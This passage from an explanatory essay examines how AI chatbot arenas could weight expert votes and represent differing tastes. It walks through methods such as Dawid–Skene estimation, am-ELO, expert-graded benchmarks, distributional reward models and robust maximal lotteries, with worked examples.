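To test the system, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to rank models released afterwards. The predicted ranking correlated above 0.98 with the later ranking from human votes. In a test with more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the higher-ranked of two models over 90% of the time when they were more than 10 points apart, and every time when they were more than 15 points apart. Arena also reports that its reward model for text predicts individual preferences 8 to 10% more accurately than general-purpose models such as GPT-5 used as judges.

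These results count against voters choosing more or less at random. But they don't show whether the votes reflect expertise, because AutoEval is judged by how well it predicts those same votes. Suppose voters consistently preferred answers with a confidently invented fact. A reward model that learned this preference would predict the ranking very well, and could correlate with human votes as closely as if every voter had checked every fact. AutoEval would fail Arena's test only if new votes departed from the pattern it learned from earlier votes.

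AutoEval could also make it easier to select models that suit voters' taste. Arena suggests using it to shortlist the most promising models from a large pool before a full evaluation with human voters. A developer with access to it could compare hundreds of variants instead of 27. Human votes after the release would correct for luck and for the reward model's errors, but not for any bias it had correctly learned from the voters.

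The reward model could help to answer the critics' question, however, because it can score any answer, including one written for an experiment. Specialists could take correct answers, plant a serious error in a copy of each without changing its length or layout, and compare the scores. If the flawed answers scored about as well, that would suggest that past voters did little to penalise such errors, though the reward model might instead have failed to learn a distinction that voters do make. Showing arena voters a sample of the same pairs would reveal which explanation is right.

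## Methods for finding and weighting expertise

To give informed votes more weight, an arena's operators would first have to identify them. They could look for signs of expertise in the prompt, the voter or the vote itself. Alternatively, they could replace the overall vote with criteria written by experts.

### Filtering prompts, people and votes

Prompt filters select battles by the difficulty or subject of the prompt, as Arena Expert does. They need only the votes an arena already has, but a changed ranking doesn't show that the selected votes are more accurate. To show that, verified experts would have to judge the same answers.

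Projects that screen people for expertise use credentials, tests or both. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional work, required at least four years in the occupation, a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. For *Xpertbench* (2026), a similar project at ByteDance, applicants took an exam in their field and completed a trial task, which a senior expert reviewed. Tests like these are safer than asking people whether they are experts, since self-described experts in English did no better than other crowd workers at interpreting pronouns. To measure how much the screening helps, a project would have to have both rejected and accepted applicants grade the same answers.

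Vote filters discard votes that look careless, for example because the voter was very quick or gave no reason. Speed is an imperfect sign, since a pharmacist may spot a wrong dose in seconds. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, instead removed the judgments that paid annotators had felt least sure about, then trained a small Llama model on the rest. Its win rate rose from 43.7% to 45.2% on ArenaHard but fell from 39.5% to 38.7% on AlpacaEval 2. AI judges decide both tests, so these small changes don't show whether experts would prefer the new answers.

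Other filters look for accounts with abnormal voting patterns. Chiang and colleagues described one for Chatbot Arena, and Zhao and colleagues use it on SciArena. It compares each of a user's votes with earlier votes on the same pair of models. Suppose the check codes a vote for the first model as 0 and for the second as 1, and 9 of 99 earlier voters chose the second. A new vote for the second model gets a p-value of (9 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.10. The check then combines the user's p-values. With a 5% risk of a false alarm, six such votes in a row could flag the account.

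*3D Arena* (2025), which ranks models that generate three-dimensional objects, similarly flags people whose votes differ sharply from the community's. It had flagged 31 of 8,096 accounts. These checks help against bots, but they could also flag an expert, such as a sculptor, whose standards differ from those of most voters.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, estimate how attentive each user is from how often they choose the stronger of two models. If fully attentive users choose it with probability $\mu$, a user with attentiveness $a$ chooses it with probability

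$$\frac{1}{2} + a\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

A user with an attentiveness of 0 chooses at random, so they pick the stronger model 50% of the time. If fully attentive users pick it 70% of the time, a user who picks it 62% of the time has an attentiveness of 0.6.

A user's votes alone can't determine both $a$ and $\mu$. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with $\mu$ at 60%, or mostly inattentive with $\mu$ at 100%. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few dozen examples to estimate $\mu$. With 40 labels, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way, so the attentiveness scores would be rough. In their experiments, keeping only attentive users' votes improved the models they trained. But if the same $\mu$ is used for everyone, an expert who often has good reason to prefer the weaker model looks inattentive.

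### How much more an expert's vote should count

Instead of dropping votes, an arena could give some of them more weight. Suppose one of two answers really is better and voters make mistakes independently. The best weight for a voter who is right with probability $p$ is then

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits this result to Nitzan and Paroush, who published it in 1982. The reasoning starts with even odds that answer B is better. A voter who is right 90% of the time is nine times as likely to choose B when B is better as when it is worse, so their vote for B multiplies the odds by 9. A vote from someone who is right 60% of the time multiplies them by only 1.5. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, which gives each voter a fixed weight.

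| Voter's accuracy | Weight | Equivalent number of voters at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 1 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 5.4 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 11.3 |

One judge who is right 90% of the time therefore outweighs five opponents who are each right 60% of the time, but not six. The judge's choice has a 54% chance of being the better answer against five opponents and a 44% chance against six. Someone who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, because their vote is evidence for the other answer.

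Weighting would reverse the result in the earlier example of ten experts among a hundred voters, where answer A won narrowly. If the arena treated the experts as 90% accurate and the lay voters as 55% accurate, the experts' eight-vote margin for B would be worth 17.6 and the lay voters' nine-vote margin for A would be worth 1.8. But the arena's operators would need to know how accurate each voter is, and they usually don't.

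### Estimating reliability without an answer key

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate people's error rates when nobody knows the true answers, using patient records as an example.

Their method gives each judge a confusion matrix, a table of how often the judge gives each answer for each true answer. In a comparison of two texts, the possible answers are A is better, B is better or a tie, so the table has nine entries. It can show, for instance, that a judge recognises clear winners but calls most close contests ties, which a single accuracy figure would not show.

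The calculation starts from a rough guess at the true answers, often the majority vote, and then alternates between two steps. The first uses the current confusion matrices to work out how probable each possible true answer $t$ is for each comparison $i$:

$$P(T_i = t) \propto \pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}$$

Here $\pi_t$ is how common answer $t$ is overall, $y_{ij}$ is the answer judge $j$ gave, and $C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}$ is the probability that judge $j$ gives that answer when $t$ is true. The second step updates each confusion matrix by comparing the judge's answers with those probabilities:

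$$C^{(j)}_{tk} = \frac{\sum_i P(T_i = t)\,[y_{ij} = k]}{\sum_i P(T_i = t)}$$

The square bracket equals 1 if the judge answered $k$ and 0 otherwise, and the sums cover the comparisons that the judge labelled. This step also sets each $\pi_t$ to the average probability of answer $t$. The two steps repeat until the estimates barely change. This procedure is called expectation–maximisation (EM).

Suppose three judges compare two answers, with no ties, and the current estimates put the first judge at 90% accuracy and the others at 60%. The first chooses B and the others choose A. If both answers were equally likely to be better beforehand, the probability that B is better is

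$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4}{0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6} = 0.80$$

The first judge prevails, and in the next step receives credit for 0.8 of a correct answer, while the others get 0.2 each.

This method doesn't account for how hard each comparison is, so it can underrate people who mostly judge hard ones. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes a later method, GLAD, that does. GLAD gives each judge an ability $\alpha$ and each item an ease $\beta$, and sets the chance of a correct answer at $1/(1 + e^{-\alpha\beta})$. A judge with an ability of 1 is right 88% of the time on an item with an ease of 2, but only 55% of the time when the ease is 0.2.

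Huang and colleagues also tried Dawid and Skene's method on the data they used for their confidence filter, 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators. They dropped the comparisons that the method classed as ties and gave more weight in training to those where reliable annotators agreed. The Llama model's win rate on ArenaHard rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, a larger gain than with the confidence filter. The win rate of a Qwen model trained the same way fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

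The gain may not have come from finding better judges. The method raised the share of comparisons classed as ties from 12% to 29%, removing many disputed comparisons from the training data. It also helped on most measures with HelpSteer2, a dataset that doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers used each judgment's position in the list as a stand-in for a person. They found systematic differences between positions, but if such a crude substitute works, removing disputed comparisons may matter more than knowing who is reliable.

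### From repeated labels to arena votes

Dawid and Skene's method compares people who judged the same item, but each arena battle gets only one vote. Because the same models are paired many times, a statistical method can instead compare each person's votes with the models' overall scores.

Crowd-BT, a 2013 method that *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) describes, adds one number per voter to the Bradley–Terry model. If $P_{ij}$ is the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability that model $i$ beats model $j$, voter $k$ chooses $i$ with probability

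$$q_k P_{ij} + (1 - q_k) P_{ji}$$

A voter with $q_k = 0.8$ votes as if someone had reversed a fifth of their choices. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, instead put the voter's ability inside the formula:

$$P_k(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta_k (r_i - r_j)}}$$

The higher a voter's ability $\theta_k$, the smaller the differences they notice. At zero they vote at random, and below zero they tend to choose the weaker model. The two methods make different predictions about an unreliable voter:

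| Stronger model's lead | Ordinary voter chooses it | Crowd-BT voter with $q = 0.8$ | am-ELO voter with half the ordinary ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 64% | 58% | 57% |
| 400 points | 91% | 75% | 76% |
| 1,000 points | 99.7% | 80% | 95% |

Crowd-BT predicts that this voter will get a fifth of even the easiest battles wrong, while am-ELO predicts errors mainly in close battles. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) argues that am-ELO's pattern fits AI judges better, because they rarely prefer a clearly worse answer but differ in how well they detect small differences. The same is probably true of most arena visitors.

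Am-ELO estimates the models' scores and the voters' abilities together. Choosing the higher-ranked of two models raises a voter's estimated ability, especially when the gap in scores is wide, and votes from people with higher ability move the scores more. However, reversing the sign of every score and every ability leaves the predictions unchanged. When Liu and colleagues ran the calculation five times without correcting for this, two runs ranked the models in one order and three in the opposite order. They fixed this by requiring the abilities to add up to 1, which in effect assumes that most people vote responsibly.

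The test of am-ELO used Chatbot Arena votes from spring 2023. It included only internet addresses that had cast at least 50 votes, which left 42 of about 13,000 addresses and 4,321 of the 33,000 votes. The measure was AUC, the probability that the method predicts a higher chance of winning for a battle that ended in a win than for one that ended in a loss. AUC rose from 0.750 to 0.758, a gain about as large as the reported uncertainty. In simulations where some voters gave corrupted answers, am-ELO scored about 0.9 out of 1 for accuracy in detecting those voters, and it kept the ranking much more stable than the ordinary method did.

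These results show that am-ELO can detect vandals and may predict the same crowd's votes slightly better, but neither test measured expertise. In *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that when judges differ in reliability, a method that accounts for this produces more precise scores from the same number of judgments. But the proof assumes that all judges are assessing the same quality, with different amounts of error. Their example is couriers rating the difficulty of a delivery route, and they explicitly set aside differences in taste.

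### When the expert looks unreliable

These methods infer voters' reliability largely from their agreement with one another, an inference that fails when most voters share a mistake. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), the key assumption of Dawid and Skene's method is that judges' errors are unrelated once the true answer is fixed.

Suppose ten crowd voters and one expert judge the same 100 pairs of answers. On 70 pairs, all eleven choose the better answer. On the other 30, the worse answer contains an attractive error that fools all ten crowd voters but not the expert. The expert is therefore right on all 100 pairs, and each crowd voter is right on 70. Dawid and Skene's method, when started from the majority vote, instead estimates that the crowd voters are right on all 100 and the expert on only 70.

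The method's assumptions are a problem, as well as its starting point. Under those assumptions, ten people are extremely unlikely to make the same 30 mistakes independently, so a single unreliable expert is a far better explanation. More voters like these ten would strengthen that conclusion.

Am-ELO can even count an expert's vote for one model in favor of the other. Suppose lay voters choose model A over model B 55% of the time and experts choose B 90% of the time. If five of a hundred voters are experts, the best fit ranks A first and gives the experts negative ability, so an expert's vote for B raises A's score. If ten are experts, the best fit ranks B first and gives the lay voters negative ability. On a real arena, experts and lay voters would probably agree about the weakest models, so experts would be more likely to get a low ability than a negative one.

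Liu and colleagues propose warning or excluding voters with low ability scores and rewarding those with high scores. This would discourage careless voting, but it would also reward people for agreeing with the leaderboard. The researchers acknowledge that the score mainly measures how well someone tells models apart and how consistent they are with other voters.

Reliability is also hard to estimate for experts who rarely vote. Huang and colleagues found that most of the annotators with the lowest reliability scores had judged too few comparisons for a stable estimate. A cardiologist who visits an arena twice a year would also judge too few.

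### Questions with known answers

Test questions with known answers can measure voters' reliability without relying on agreement between them. Suppose the arena's operators know the right answer to ten of the 100 pairs above, including three of the deceptive ones. If they measure reliability on these ten alone, they correctly find that the crowd voters are right 70% of the time and the expert 100%.

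Adding the ten known answers to Dawid and Skene's calculation would still leave the crowd voters rated at 97% and the expert at 73%, because the voters' agreement on the other 90 pairs would outweigh those ten. The test must also include deceptive questions, since everyone would get full marks on the easy ones. Ten questions give only a rough estimate, because someone who is right 70% of the time will usually score from five to nine.

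Even correct reliability figures don't solve the problem of shared errors. Ten voters who are each 70% accurate and all agree have a combined weight of 8.5, while an expert who is 99% accurate has a weight of 4.6, so the crowd outvotes the expert. The formula counts one mistake made by ten people as ten separate pieces of evidence. If the test shows that these voters always make the same mistakes, the arena should count them as a single voter with a weight of 0.85.

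Arenas rarely have known answers because, as Cai and Li point out, a platform can't control its users' prompts or require people to judge the same thing twice. It could offer visitors prepared test battles, but a good score on chemistry would be weak evidence of how well someone judges answers about contract law.

Matters of taste have no answer key. Experts could choose the better of two wedding speeches, but a test scored against their choice would measure whether voters share the experts' taste.

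### Paying experts to write and grade

Some projects avoid the problem of finding experts in a crowd by hiring them. GDPval, XpertBench and Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *ProfBench*, take different approaches:

| | GDPval | ProfBench | XpertBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the tasks | Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience | 38 professionals | Researchers and professionals with at least three years' experience |
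| What the graders judge | Which piece of finished work is better | 15 to 60 yes-or-no criteria per task, written by the task's author | Mostly 15 to 40 yes-or-no criteria per task, drafted by an AI and revised by experts |
| Who grades | Other experts in the occupation, without seeing the models' names | The task's author for three models, an AI judge for later ones | An AI judge, guided by an example that experts have graded |
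| Coverage | 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations, 220 of them public | 80 tasks in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting | 1,346 tasks in seven fields, 245 of them in the main test |
| Expert time | Over an hour per comparison | 10 to 20 hours per task | At least one further expert reviews each set of criteria |

GDPval stays closest to an arena because people still choose between whole pieces of work, but it takes a lot of expert time. With nine comparisons per task for each model, testing one model on the 220 public tasks took about 2,000 hours. The researchers also trained an AI grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement between experts, but they still recommend human grading.

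GDPval's experts rewarded presentation too. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the 2025 results, with 47.6% of its work rated at least as good as a human professional's. It stood out for formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. Replacing a crowd with experts therefore won't necessarily put the most accurate model first. This doesn't mean the experts judged badly, since layout is part of the job when the task is to make slides.

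Professionals agree much more on whether an answer meets yes-or-no criteria than experts do on which answer they prefer overall. When other professionals checked part of ProfBench's grading, the kappa was 0.912. Grading also costs less once the criteria exist, at about $12 for a complete run with an AI judge. However, the kappa doesn't show that the criteria are the right ones, and reviewers asked for improvements to 41% of them during the project.

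*Xpertbench* compares its AI judge with human experts. The judge agreed with them more often than it disagreed, by 52 percentage points, which would mean 76% agreement if there were no ties. The benchmark covers more fields than ProfBench but excludes tasks that depend on subjective preference, so its scores are of little use for deciding which model writes the most enjoyable story.

### What written criteria leave out

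Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how much of people's taste can be captured by written criteria. Their dataset, CreativePreferences, has 317 million judgments of 2.8 million texts in seven fields. The judgments all come from outside the study and include upvotes on stories, decisions to accept academic papers or computer code, and prizes.

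The team compared different ways of predicting which texts people had favoured. One used computer programs that check specific features, such as whether code passes its tests. Another added written criteria, such as "every inference warranted", which a language model scored. A third, the full model, learned directly from the texts and people's choices, so it could pick up patterns that nobody had described. The share of preference that the criteria capture is

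$$\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{criteria}} - 0.5}{\text{AUC}_{\text{full}} - 0.5}$$

where 0.5 is the AUC of random guessing. For upvotes on a Reddit forum for short stories, the criteria reached 0.665 and the full model 0.792, so the criteria captured about 57% of what the full model could predict.

The criteria accounted for at least 85% of predictable, shared preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and 61 to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. The share was lower for some individual tasks within a field, down to 72% in code and 74% in mathematics. Because these figures exclude personal taste and noise, a share of 85% doesn't mean that the criteria predict 85% of choices. Given one favoured story and one other from the Reddit forum, the criteria would rank the favoured one higher only about two times in three.

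The criteria captured experts' selections best and community votes worst. For academic papers, they captured 64% of what the full model could predict about prizes, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. The contrast was much sharper in fiction, where they captured everything the full model could predict about experts' best-of lists but only 57% for readers' upvotes. The gap between the criteria and the full model also tended to be larger when more people took part in a judgment.

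This result counts against the view that crowds mostly reward a few obvious features, because such a taste should have been easy to describe. But the evidence comes from people who upvote stories on a forum, not from arena voters judging answers to their own questions. Experts' choices may also be easier to describe because experts often work from stated standards.

To see what the criteria missed, two people read texts that scored high with the full model but not on the criteria. Many of these texts were clearly written, contained a twist, or had a novel idea or style. Overused idioms were common in texts without this gap in scores. Written criteria may therefore miss some of what separates a fresh answer from a generic one.

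When the criteria and the full model ranked different stories first in the same group, readers' favourite was the full model's top story 1.5 times as often as the criteria's. For citations of academic papers, the ratio was 4.4 to 1. Training a model only to satisfy written criteria could therefore move it away from what readers like.

More criteria would probably not close the gap. With 144 criteria for the Reddit stories, the AUC was 0.665, and Spangher and colleagues estimated that it would level off at 0.668. But a language model applied these criteria, so the study measures how much of people's taste developers can put into words for an AI judge. Human experts using the same list might capture more of that taste by recognising "subtext" or "rhythm" where the model does not.

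## Methods for representing different tastes instead of averaging them

Knowing which of two people is the better judge doesn't help when they want different kinds of wedding speech. Researchers have tried four ways of keeping such differences instead of averaging them: ranking models separately for each prompt or topic, training reward models that record disagreement, letting users say what they want, and choosing several models rather than one winner.

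### A ranking for every prompt

Arena already publishes rankings for broad categories, but narrow categories would need too many votes. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SQL, a language for querying databases. A stable SQL ranking takes 3,000 to 5,000 votes on SQL prompts. Only 0.6% of Arena's prompts involve SQL, so the site would have to collect around a million votes in total.

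The team, which included Arena's founders, trained a system to predict the ranking from the prompt. They replaced the part of a small language model that outputs words with one that outputs a Bradley–Terry strength for each of 130 models. The Bradley–Terry formula then turns these strengths into predicted win rates for that prompt.

The system was trained on up to 1.5 million Arena votes. Because it reads the prompt, votes on one SQL question can inform its predictions for another. On 41,507 votes held out of training, it predicted the winner better than the overall leaderboard did, and its improvement over the leaderboard was several times the leaderboard's improvement over a coin toss.

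In January 2025, the team entered the system in the arena as if it were a model. It passed each prompt to whichever of 34 models it predicted would do best. The best version reached first place with 1389 points, 25 more than the strongest of those models. That lead corresponds to winning 54% of battles between the two.

One variant also learns from votes that reject both answers. It adds an imaginary bad model with a strength of zero, and the chance that a voter rejects answers from models $A$ and $B$, with strengths $r_A$ and $r_B$, is

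$$P(\text{both bad}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

Voters would reject both answers a third of the time when the two models have strengths of 0, but only 6% of the time when they have strengths of 2. Unlike an ordinary Arena score, a model's strength here gives some indication of whether its answers are good enough, not just whether they beat other models' answers.

A company can also combine the predicted rankings for its own past prompts. In tests on Chinese and mathematics prompts, 100 to 250 prompts were enough to produce a ranking close to the one from actual votes in the same category.

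The system bases its ranking only on the prompt, so someone who wants a short answer and someone who wants a lecture get the same ranking if they ask the same question. It also predicts what crowd voters would choose, so on a question about medicines it favours the models that the crowd liked on similar questions. There is some evidence that it can still choose models well. On LiveBench, which has an answer key, using it to choose a model for each question scored higher than any single model in the pool.

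### Letting readers set the weights

Jung and colleagues built a leaderboard that changes its ranking according to the topics a reader selects and how much weight the reader gives them. They sorted 135,634 LMArena votes into 400 narrow topics, grouped into 53 larger ones. Readers can also look at sample prompts.

Representing different tastes separately is useful because the default mix of topics is odd. About 30% of the prompts concern programming and AI. More than 1,000 are only greetings, and voters still picked a winner in 79% of those battles. A school choosing a tutoring model has little reason to count votes on either kind of prompt.

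Model rankings for home maintenance and applied engineering nearly match the overall ranking, with correlations above 0.93, but the correlation for data processing is only 0.60. None of the eight Claude models made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1 ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics.

Ten people with experience of building or evaluating AI tried the tool. One of them ignored a model's 100% win rate in a mathematics education category because it was based on so few votes. A study of ten people can't show whether the tool leads to better choices. Jung and colleagues also warn that users may set weights that reflect narrow aims or their organisation's biases. A manager who already prefers one supplier could keep adjusting the weights until that supplier's model came first. The weights apply only to topics, so votes within each topic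 are still pooled.

### Reward models that record disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved the link between Bradley–Terry and Borda count, also proposed a way to detect what pooling hides. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. In the simpler version, the range is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the probability that people prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$ is

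$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. A large $\sigma$ marks an answer that divides people. Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores, so it can also represent two opposed camps.

The researchers tested the method on a dataset that mixed two kinds of judgment. Some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, but the data given to the reward model didn't include which question each rater had answered. They calculated how much of the variation in scores came from differences between answers rather than disagreement about the same answer. With the bell-curve version, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined, which showed that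 the method had detected that information was missing.

They then made the reward model more cautious by judging each answer on the lowest 1% of its possible scores. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. The cautious version with a fixed list of scores did so 13% of the time, and its accuracy at judging helpfulness was only two percentage points lower, at 66%.

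This caution makes sense for safety but could make answers blander. In the earlier example, the distinctive option is worth 10 to most users and 0 to the rest. The lowest values any user gives the distinctive, safe and dull options are 0, 1 and 2, respectively. A reward model that had the correct values but scored each option only by its lowest would rank the dull one first, although only 10% of users like it best. For matters of taste, the range is more useful as a sign that people disagree than as something to minimise.

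Distributional preference learning also doesn't show which preferences go together. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, address this by training several reward models, each with a weight and its own consistent preferences. The weights should match the split among people, so if 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the reward models that score A higher should have 70% of the total weight. The method tries to minimise the average of $(\hat{p} - p)^2$ over all pairs of answers, where $p$ is the share of people and $\hat{p}$ is the share of weight.

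For this one pair, a single reward model that picks a side does best by choosing A. Its $\hat{p}$ is 100%, so its error is $0.3^2 = 0.09$. Two reward models that disagree, weighted 70% and 30%, together have no error. A developer could train a separate chatbot on each reward model, then show users several answers, let them choose a chatbot, or pick a chatbot for them at random in proportion to the weights.

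The researchers trained the reward models one at a time, each on the errors left by the earlier ones. On four datasets, one using AI scores instead of human judgments, two to four reward models matched the splits better than any single model that always picks one side could. This is an easy comparison to win, because an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model can also predict a 70–30 split. Its weakness appears later, when training pushes a chatbot towards whichever answer scores higher.

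The datasets also had several judgments of each pair, whereas an arena battle gets one vote. In theory, a very large number of single votes could replace the repeated judgments, because the extra noise adds the same amount to every candidate's error. The experiments didn't test this.

The reward models also may not correspond to real groups of people, because many different populations can produce the same splits, as with the two imaginary electorates of Haghtalab and colleagues. The reward model with 30% of the weight might combine the tastes of people who like short answers with those of people who like formal ones, and suit neither group.

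### Asking people what they want

Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, studied 10,794 English LMArena battles on creative or everyday subjects. Voters picked a winner in 78.8% of them. Two annotators reread 50 of these battles and considered both answers acceptable in over 92%.

This suggests that votes on such prompts often express a preference between two adequate answers, so a vote against the majority needn't be a mistake. But a sample of 50 battles has a margin of error of about eight points, and the researchers had already removed battles in which the voter rejected both answers. An acceptable answer can be generic, so the result doesn't show that either answer was especially good.

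For each battle, GPT-4o generated general reasons for preferring either answer. The reasons favouring winning answers were not noticeably different from those favouring losing answers. For example, some voters wanted detail and others wanted brevity. Seven existing reward models, which assume one shared taste, picked the voter's choice only 60 to 69% of the time.

The researchers then trained customisable reward models, which read a prompt, two answers and a list of criteria, and choose the answer that fits the criteria better. Their best accuracy was 97.27%, compared with 91.96% for GPT-4.1. GPT-4o had written the criteria while looking at both answers, so these figures measure how well a model matches a description to an answer, not how well it predicts votes.

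On the resulting leaderboard, users choose from 87 topics and write their own criteria. The reward model then compares each language model's answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Asking for long or short answers produced almost opposite rankings, with about nine in ten pairs of models changing order. This shows that the tool responds to instructions, although length is among the easiest qualities to recognise.

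Users give up the convenience of voting for what they like, and they may not be able to describe what they like. For example, the written criteria that Spangher and colleagues tested missed much of what predicted readers' upvotes for short stories.

### A set of models instead of a winner

Another approach keeps simple votes but doesn't require them to produce one winner. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* proposed maximal lotteries for comparing AI systems, and *Jackpot!* proposed them for training language models on people's preferences. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* later extended maximal lotteries to groups that disagree.

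The calculation starts with a majority-margin matrix, a table with a row and a column for each model. If model $i$ beat model $j$ in $w_{ij}$ battles and lost $w_{ji}$, the entry is

$$M_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij} - w_{ji}}{w_{ij} + w_{ji}}$$

A model that wins 80 of 100 battles has a margin of 0.6, and one that wins half has a margin of 0. The win rate is half the margin plus one half.

A lottery gives each model a probability $p_i$ of being drawn. A maximal lottery is the one that does best against its most difficult opponent:

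$$\max_p \; \min_j \; \sum_i p_i M_{ij}$$

The best achievable value is always 0, so no model beats a maximal lottery more than half the time on average. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets all the probability; otherwise, several models share the probability. The method doesn't assume that the models' strengths lie on one scale, so it can handle cycles like rock, paper, scissors.

A maximal lottery still pools everyone's votes. A robust lottery looks for the best result in the worst case across a whole set of matrices $\mathcal{M}$, such as one for each group of voters and every possible mixture of them:

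$$\max_p \; \min_{M \in \mathcal{M}} \; \min_j \; \sum_i p_i M_{ij}$$

### Three models and two languages

The paper illustrates the problem with three models and two groups of voters. Every margin is 0.6 in one direction or the other, so the preferred model in each pair wins 80% of the time. English speakers prefer model 1 to both others, and model 2 to model 3. Spanish speakers agree that 1 beats 2 and 2 beats 3, but they prefer 3 to 1:

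| Margin | English speakers | Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 over model 2 ($M_{12}$) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Model 2 over model 3 ($M_{23}$) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Model 1 over model 3 ($M_{13}$) | 0.6 | −0.6 |

Among English speakers, model 1 is the Condorcet winner and gets all the probability. Spanish speakers' preferences form a cycle, so each model gets a third.

Pooling the votes makes the result depend heavily on the exact mix of voters. If 51% of voters are English speakers, model 1 narrowly beats model 3 and gets all the probability. If 49% are, model 3 narrowly beats model 1, and the two share almost all the probability equally.

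The robust lottery picks model 1 with probability two thirds and model 2 with probability one third. The table shows each lottery's lowest win rate against any single model, with a model counted as winning half its battles against itself.

| Lottery | Models 1, 2 and 3 | Worst case, English speakers | Worst case, Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, English majority | 100%, 0%, 0% | 50% | 20% |
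| Spanish speakers only | 33%, 33%, 33% | 30% | 50% |
| Robust | 67%, 33%, 0% | 40% | 40% |

For Spanish speakers, the hardest opponent is model 3. Model 1 beats it 20% of the time and model 2 beats it 80% of the time, so the robust lottery wins $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 20\% + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 80\% = 40\%$. For English speakers, the hardest opponent is model 1. The lottery wins 50% of the time when it draws model 1 and 20% of the time when it draws model 2, which also averages to 40% with the same weights. Compared with the pooled choice, the worst case improves by 20 points for Spanish speakers and falls by 10 points for English speakers.

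Neither group gets its best result, and the compromise is necessary only if one lottery has to serve both. A service that knew each user's language could give English speakers model 1 and Spanish speakers their own lottery, and both groups would have a worst case of 50%.

### Robust lotteries on Arena's votes

The researchers applied the method to 37,109 LMArena votes on 23 models, grouped by the language of the prompt. The pooled lottery gave all the probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery spread it over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. OpenAI's o3 also gained probability when the researchers repeated the calculation on resampled votes, so it is uncertain exactly which models belong in the set.

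On the fifth of the votes held back for testing, the robust lottery raised the win rate of the worst-served language group and modestly lowered the win rates of the best-served groups. Its overall win rate was about 2 points lower on these votes than on the votes used to calculate it, compared with a drop of about 6 points for the pooled lottery.

The researchers adjust the amount of protection by setting how much of the population's weight can shift between groups, from none, which gives the pooled lottery, to all of it, which protects every group fully. They also derived a formula for how large a shift the uncertainty about group sizes would justify. For four languages and 37,109 votes, it gives about 2.5% at 95% confidence. Choosing much more protection than that is a decision about fairness that statistics alone can't settle.

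The robust lottery gives all the probability to a model that wins a majority against every rival in every group. Adding weaker near-copies of a model doesn't take probability away from its rivals. Borda count lacks this protection, as Halpern and colleagues explain in their survey of social choice and AI.

A lottery doesn't rank the models, so it produces no leaderboard. Few people would want their chatbot chosen at random, so it makes more sense for a buyer to treat the lottery as a shortlist of models that cover one another's weaknesses.

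### When no answer on offer fits

All these methods learn from choices between answers that a model has already written, so they miss any taste that none of those answers satisfies.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) was an early attempt to collect preferences from a broader range of people. The team recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowd workers from many countries, including samples that matched the British and American censuses. The team steered the conversations towards values and controversies, where people often disagree. Each rating links to the rater's pseudonymous profile, so researchers can follow one person's choices, which they can't do with LMArena's public votes.

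But recruiting varied people isn't enough if the answers are alike. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a study led by Meta, Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose from four answers to each. Three were written to differ in values, such as a religious, a secular and a balanced answer, and the fourth was a standard answer from Meta's Llama 3.3.

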